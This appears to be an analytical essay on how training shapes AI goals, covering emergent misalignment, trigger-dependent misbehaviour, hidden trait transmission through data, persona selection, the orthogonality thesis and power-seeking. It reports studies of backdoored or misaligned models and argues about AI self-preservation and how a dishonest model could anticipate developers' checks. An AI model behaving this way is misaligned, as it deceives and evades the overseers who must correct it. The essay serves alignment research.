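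Training can also instil behaviour that depends on a trigger when the data requires it. *Emergent Misalignment* describes models trained to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appears in the request. They became broadly misaligned, but only when the trigger was present, so somebody who didn't know it would see nothing wrong. This behaviour has the same form as pursuing red boxes before 2030 and blue ones afterwards.

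A model can also pick up a disposition from data in which people see no trace of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model made malicious by training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too.

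To find out what such training changes, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models that other researchers had trained to behave oddly. Their version of the crosscoder gives extra weight to small differences between the original and the trained model. They looked at the words that most strongly activated the features it found:

| What the model had learned | What activated the features |
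|---|---|
| General misbehaviour from bad advice | Role-play, seduction, manipulation, risky investments |
| False claims about abortion | States, votes, majorities and percentages |
| A hidden preference, learned from number sequences | Cats together with scores and levels; plain numbers |

These are all familiar subjects. Another model had learned to hide the word "gold" while giving hints about it, an unusual goal that involves a common word. Of the five kinds of goal, the ones in these experiments are new combinations of concepts the models already had.

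The goals found in these experiments use familiar concepts partly because researchers chose goals they could describe. They trained the models on examples written in ordinary words, or on numbers generated by a model that already had the preference. The methods are also better suited to finding familiar concepts. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show only which existing features became stronger or weaker, so it would miss a new one. Kassem and colleagues' method can represent new features, but people still have to recognize what those features respond to. The experiments therefore show that odd goals don't require new concepts, but leave open whether training can instil a goal that uses one.

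The maze agents are a partial exception because they learned their features from reward rather than text. The feature "bright in the green input" is easy to describe after the fact, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found it only by training hundreds of agents.

### Will models' goals stay human-like?

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic proposed a general account of such results, the *persona selection model*. On this view, a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. People can then predict much of an assistant's behaviour by asking what sort of character would have given the answers that training rewarded. The goals of a misaligned assistant should resemble those of some character in human writing, such as a villain or a cheat. The researchers left open whether the account covers everything an assistant does and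 whether it will hold as companies use more reinforcement learning.

The March 2026 post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* doubts that a kind and helpful persona can be relied on to make artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe. One reason is that human text contains no real examples of a superintelligent assistant. A model that became superintelligent through reward training would have to extrapolate how a kind and helpful character behaves with abilities that no such character has ever had. Several extrapolations could fit everything people have written, and people might not endorse the one the model arrives at.

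The experiments on emergent misalignment support the first view for the models they tested. Wang and colleagues chose features by their effect on behaviour before looking at what the features responded to, and still found that they responded to characters. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model that had only learned to predict text, so the effect doesn't depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant. Nadaf is more cautious about where the structure comes from, because he extracted it from a model that had already been through that training.

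These experiments don't test the disputed case, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples changes a model very little. Wang and colleagues note that longer training might change a model's internal features so much that their method would no longer work. AlphaZero's concepts moved away from human ones as it improved, but it never learned from human text. A language model that spent most of its training on reward would start with human characters learned from text and might end up unlike them.

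Brown and Young's results suggest that early goals can survive later training. If the same is true of language models, that would favour the persona account. But their agents had only two training stages of equal length, and the second goal was as easy to see as the first. A better test would be to train a language model on reward for much longer and regularly check whether the features that control its choices still respond to characters in ordinary text.

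## What follows for the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", a claim known as the *orthogonality thesis*. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. For example, an AI could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis contradicts the idea that AI systems will become more moral as they become more intelligent, which seems to be an unspoken assumption, according to Myers and Everett in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*

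Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, because he could be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

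Bostrom allows some exceptions. Complex motivations take up memory, so a very unintelligent system may be unable to have them. An agent may also need to connect a motivation to how it makes decisions before it counts as having that motivation. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, restates the first exception. One member of the group added that people have goals a cow can't conceive of, and that a superintelligence would probably have goals we can't conceive of.

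The warehouse robot that can't represent weight is a simple agent in this sense. But a highly intelligent system can still be simple in one respect. KataGo plays Go better than any person, yet it misjudges groups of stones that form a loop. A system's general ability is therefore only a rough guide to which goals it can have.

### Arguments that such agents are possible

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs 20 years to check what its goal is can't function. Armstrong sets such goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

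Armstrong imagines a being with unlimited computing power that designs a machine to serve some goal G as well as possible, where the machine must be one that could exist in our world. If the being succeeds, then an effective machine with goal G is possible, even though the being itself is not. Somebody who denies the thesis has to believe that for some G the being must fail. They also have to believe that a rich society would fail if it spent a million years trying to build the machine, and that no pattern of rewards or evolutionary pressure could ever produce it. Armstrong thinks these are extraordinarily strong claims.

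He also argues that if we can build an AI as capable as a person, we can presumably build one with any goal that some person has had, including those of saints, serial killers and crowds who enjoyed public torture.

Armstrong's first argument requires an ideal agent that already has goal G. To get one, he pairs any measurable goal with a reward and gives the reward to AIXI. In a footnote he sets aside the difficulty of connecting a measurement to what it is supposed to measure, which is the difficulty that makes the diamond maximizer hard to build. This leaves a gap in the argument because we don't know how to build such agents, but that is not a reason to think they are impossible, since minds with goals about diamonds, such as a jeweller's, already exist.

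Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis in Arbital's article on it. In the *weak form*, for every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the *strong form*, this agent doesn't have to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because building it involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. To test the strong form, he imagines aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well.

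A missing concept doesn't refute the strong form. If the aliens offered to pay the warehouse robot for heavy boxes, it still couldn't tell which boxes were heavy, so it would do as badly as a robot that wanted heavy boxes for their own sake. Both robots would need to learn about weight. The example would cast doubt on the strong form only if agents could learn about weight when paid to but not when they wanted heavy boxes for their own sake.

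Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the vault example, is less confident in the thesis than Yudkowsky, who gave it a 99% probability. According to Arbital, Christiano sees a significant probability that only some tractable goals would be stable in a powerful AI that reflects on and retrains itself. For example, such an AI might be able to check its retraining only against goals about its own sensory data. In the discussion below the article, Christiano says human values seem much more likely to fail in this way than the goal of making paperclips. Limits on an AI's possible goals are therefore not automatically reassuring, since they could rule out the goals we want it to have.

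### Possible agents and the agents that training produces

The thesis concerns which agents could exist. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong points out that a real AI will come from a specific team using specific methods, which will probably aim at a small part of the space of goals. For designers, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about AI for often going from the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that one is likely.

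Of the 512 maze agents trained on a white line, only one was both good at the maze and strongly guided by colour rather than shape. That agent proves that the combination is possible, but someone who trained a single agent would have been very unlikely to get it.

The thesis also doesn't require every design to accept every goal. Yudkowsky's own exception is AIXI-tl, whose goals have to be functions of what it senses. It is easy to confuse two claims here:

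- For every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it well.
- There is a possible agent that can pursue every tractable goal well.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, for any goal and any level of intelligence, there could be a system that has both. It doesn't imply that any one system can optimize for every goal.

### The cost of being able to switch goals

Beren Millidge makes a related distinction in *Orthogonality is expensive*. *Orthogonality in design* means that engineers could build an agent for any goal. *Orthogonality at runtime* means that an agent could switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. A planner with a separate world model and reward function has the second kind, because someone can replace the reward function without changing the rest.

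Engineers often give up some of this flexibility because planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation. Instead, they train a network to output good actions directly, so the computation done in training serves many later decisions. The network's weights then depend on the goal it was trained for, and its policy may be terrible for another goal. If the network is trained only on reward, it may also lack information that a later goal depends on.

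Suppose boxes differ in 20 yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are red, heavy or fragile. A robot that will only ever fetch red boxes has to detect one property, while a robot that must accept any goal about the boxes has to detect all 20, even if its current goal depends on only one. The properties can occur in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so writing down an arbitrary list of which combinations to fetch takes about a million bits, far more than writing "fetch the red ones".

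In the grid-world experiments on successor features, adding features led to larger learning errors, which supports Millidge's point on a small scale. Even a very capable agent might not keep all of its flexibility. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to delete part of a goal if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will almost certainly never matter.

Several readers of Millidge's post replied that the thesis had always been about design. Millidge first put the distinction in a footnote, then moved it into the main text after one of these readers complained. Another reader argued that only a very weak form of the thesis is needed for dangerous AI to be the default. The difficulty of switching goals doesn't answer that argument, because an AI that can pursue only one goal is still dangerous if that goal is bad.

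Some goals are still easier to instil than others. One reader suggested that a system trained to chat would easily learn friendly human values, while one trained to win long games would easily learn to seek power. On this view, alignment gets harder as companies train more agents to carry out long plans.

Another reader proposed that language models have a limited kind of runtime flexibility, which lets them pursue any goal a person might plausibly have. This fits the experiments in which Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a coding model read from its prompt and the model switched tasks. Predicting human text requires a model to keep information relevant to a huge range of human goals, so it largely takes on the burden Millidge describes before anyone chooses a goal. The same training does not favor keeping distinctions that never affect what people write.

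### Does intelligence need human values?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models. An agent in the real world could consider a practically unlimited number of facts and consequences, but has to ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen calls this the *frame problem*. He notes that a buyer might easily judge a product by 24 criteria. Even if a product could only meet or fail each one, there would be nearly 17 million combinations to rank.

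Living things avoid this problem because evolution has given them values that narrow their choices. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen argues that language models get a similar sense of what is relevant from human text, and absorb human values along with it. An intelligence without such values would have too many choices to search through. He also thinks that language models lack any drive of their own to survive or dominate, since their goals come from their users' prompts.

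Arbital's article predates this critique but contains an answer to its main step. It accepts that an efficient agent needs some way to decide which experiments to run and which questions to use its computing power on. But the goal of making paperclips can supply those priorities, because science, money and allies all help with making paperclips. A person who took the aliens' offer would still have a sense of what was relevant. No agent can compute the best possible plan for the whole world, but that is as true for kind goals as it is for paperclips. AlphaZero plays chess extremely well without searching every continuation of a game.

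Heylighen's claim that models absorb values as they learn is better supported, at least if it means that they learn to represent those values. But a model can represent a value without acting on it. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still had its knowledge of human life, and it used that knowledge to recommend a hitman. Heylighen's point about drives may hold for a model that only answers questions, but it is less reassuring for one that carries out long tasks, because a user can supply a harmful goal and reward can instil one. Heylighen concludes that the real challenge is to make sure models apply the ethical values they have learned.

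Other critics, Müller and Cannon, argue that a superintelligence should be able to ask whether its goals are reasonable and morally defensible, since people can. It might therefore settle on reasonable goals. Dung, who discusses this argument in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, defends the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and notes that its opponents must show that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain which final goals a system has.

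Bostrom considered the idea that some moral beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. He answered that an agent could have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, or could be very good at planning without ever acquiring them. Arbital adds that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become moral if that meant fewer paperclips. This argument is persuasive for an agent with one settled goal, but Soares's objection to Turner still applies to an agent with many competing drives.

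### Where the argument for catastrophe needs arbitrary goals

The orthogonality thesis is only one premise in the usual argument that misaligned AI could be catastrophic. The other well-known premise is *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's claim that some things, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any final goal. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

| Premise | Does it need arbitrary goals? |
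|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build an AI capable of taking power from people. | No |
| 2. High intelligence doesn't guarantee that the AI's final goals are good for people. | No. It is enough that an intelligent AI could have one harmful goal |
| 3. Training may give the AI a harmful final goal that nobody intended. | Only if the reason given is that harmful goals vastly outnumber good ones |
| 4. Gaining power would help the AI to achieve that goal. | No, but it must hold for the goals that training can produce |
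| 5. A world arranged to suit that goal would be terrible for people. | No. The goal only has to leave out something people need |

If an AI's goals must be functions of its learned concepts, the counting argument for the third premise is weaker, because the AI could not have most of the goals it counts. Other reasons for the third premise don't depend on counting. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to run to the end of the level because the coin had always been there during training, and "run right" is a simple, familiar goal.

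For the fourth premise, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers what would follow if agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power. It concludes only that, before deploying a very capable AI, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. But "most possible goals" includes many that training could never instil. If developers knew which concepts an AI had, they could instead ask whether power would help with the goals it might acquire.

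Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. This applies to "keep customers satisfied for the next ten years" as much as to making paperclips. It applies much less to an AI whose only goal is to finish the next hour's work. Limiting how far ahead an AI's goals extend would therefore weaken the fourth premise more than limiting the concepts those goals use.

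### Familiar concepts in worthless goals

The standard examples of alien goals mostly use ordinary concepts. Any language model has concepts of paperclips, sand and pi. A goal can therefore fall well within a model's learned concepts and still be worthless to people.

Heylighen recounts another of Yudkowsky's examples, a response to Hibbard's proposal that a superintelligence should maximize human happiness. If the AI measured happiness by counting smiling faces, it could get the highest count by filling the universe with tiny smileys. Hibbard and others objected that an AI that reduced happiness to smileys could hardly be called intelligent. But the AI could understand that smileys aren't happy and pursue them anyway, if smileys were the concept that training had connected to its choices.

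An AI whose goal includes most of what people value may still produce a bad result. Suppose people need food, health and freedom, and an AI has 12 units of resources to divide among them. The AI's goal includes food and health but not freedom, so it spends 6 units on each of the first two and nothing on freedom. If the value of the result to people is the product of the three amounts, the best division gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, while the AI's division gives 6 × 6 × 0 = 0. If the value is instead the sum of their square roots, the best division gives 6 and the AI's gives about 4.9, a loss of 18%. Both cases use the same three familiar concepts, but they differ in whether more food and health can make up for having no freedom.

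Ngo's argument that intelligence may simplify goals was an attempt to explain why an AI might fill the universe with *squiggles*, tiny patterns that mean nothing to people. Yudkowsky commented that his wider argument doesn't depend on squiggles being small or simple, and that the AI could build giant mechanical clocks instead. His concern is that the results would have no value even to someone with a very broad view of what is valuable.

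He considers small patterns an obvious guess because an agent that gets one point per object can make more objects if each is as small as possible. When asked for a number, he put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles at about one in four, and said this estimate could be off by a factor of 10 or even 100. He also wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out to be far more complicated than human ones. So evidence that AI goals use rich human concepts would count against the squiggle prediction but not against his main worry.

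### If the concepts are mostly human

Human-like concepts would still make a practical difference. Bostrom suggests that we could predict something about a digital mind copied from a person's brain, because it might inherit that person's motivations, though copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model isn't a copy of anybody, but if its goals consist of concepts from human text, its failures should resemble things people have seen before, such as flattery, cheating and revenge. Companies already defend against dishonest employees, for instance by requiring two people to approve a payment or having outsiders check the accounts.

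Developers also have a better chance of finding a goal if they have a word for it. Wang and colleagues could recognize the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o from the texts that activated it, and the feature became more active before tests showed any misaligned answers. If a goal were built on a concept that no person has, researchers might see a feature become more active but be unable to tell what it meant. Even an honest model might not be able to explain it.

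This advantage could shrink as companies train models more heavily on reward. The effect of that training is also the main uncertainty in the dispute over whether assistants will keep human-like personas. Human concepts also create risks. Armstrong's list of human motivations includes some that would be appalling in a powerful AI. And a model that has read about embezzlers has also read how auditors catch them, so a dishonest model with human concepts would have some idea of what its developers were looking for.
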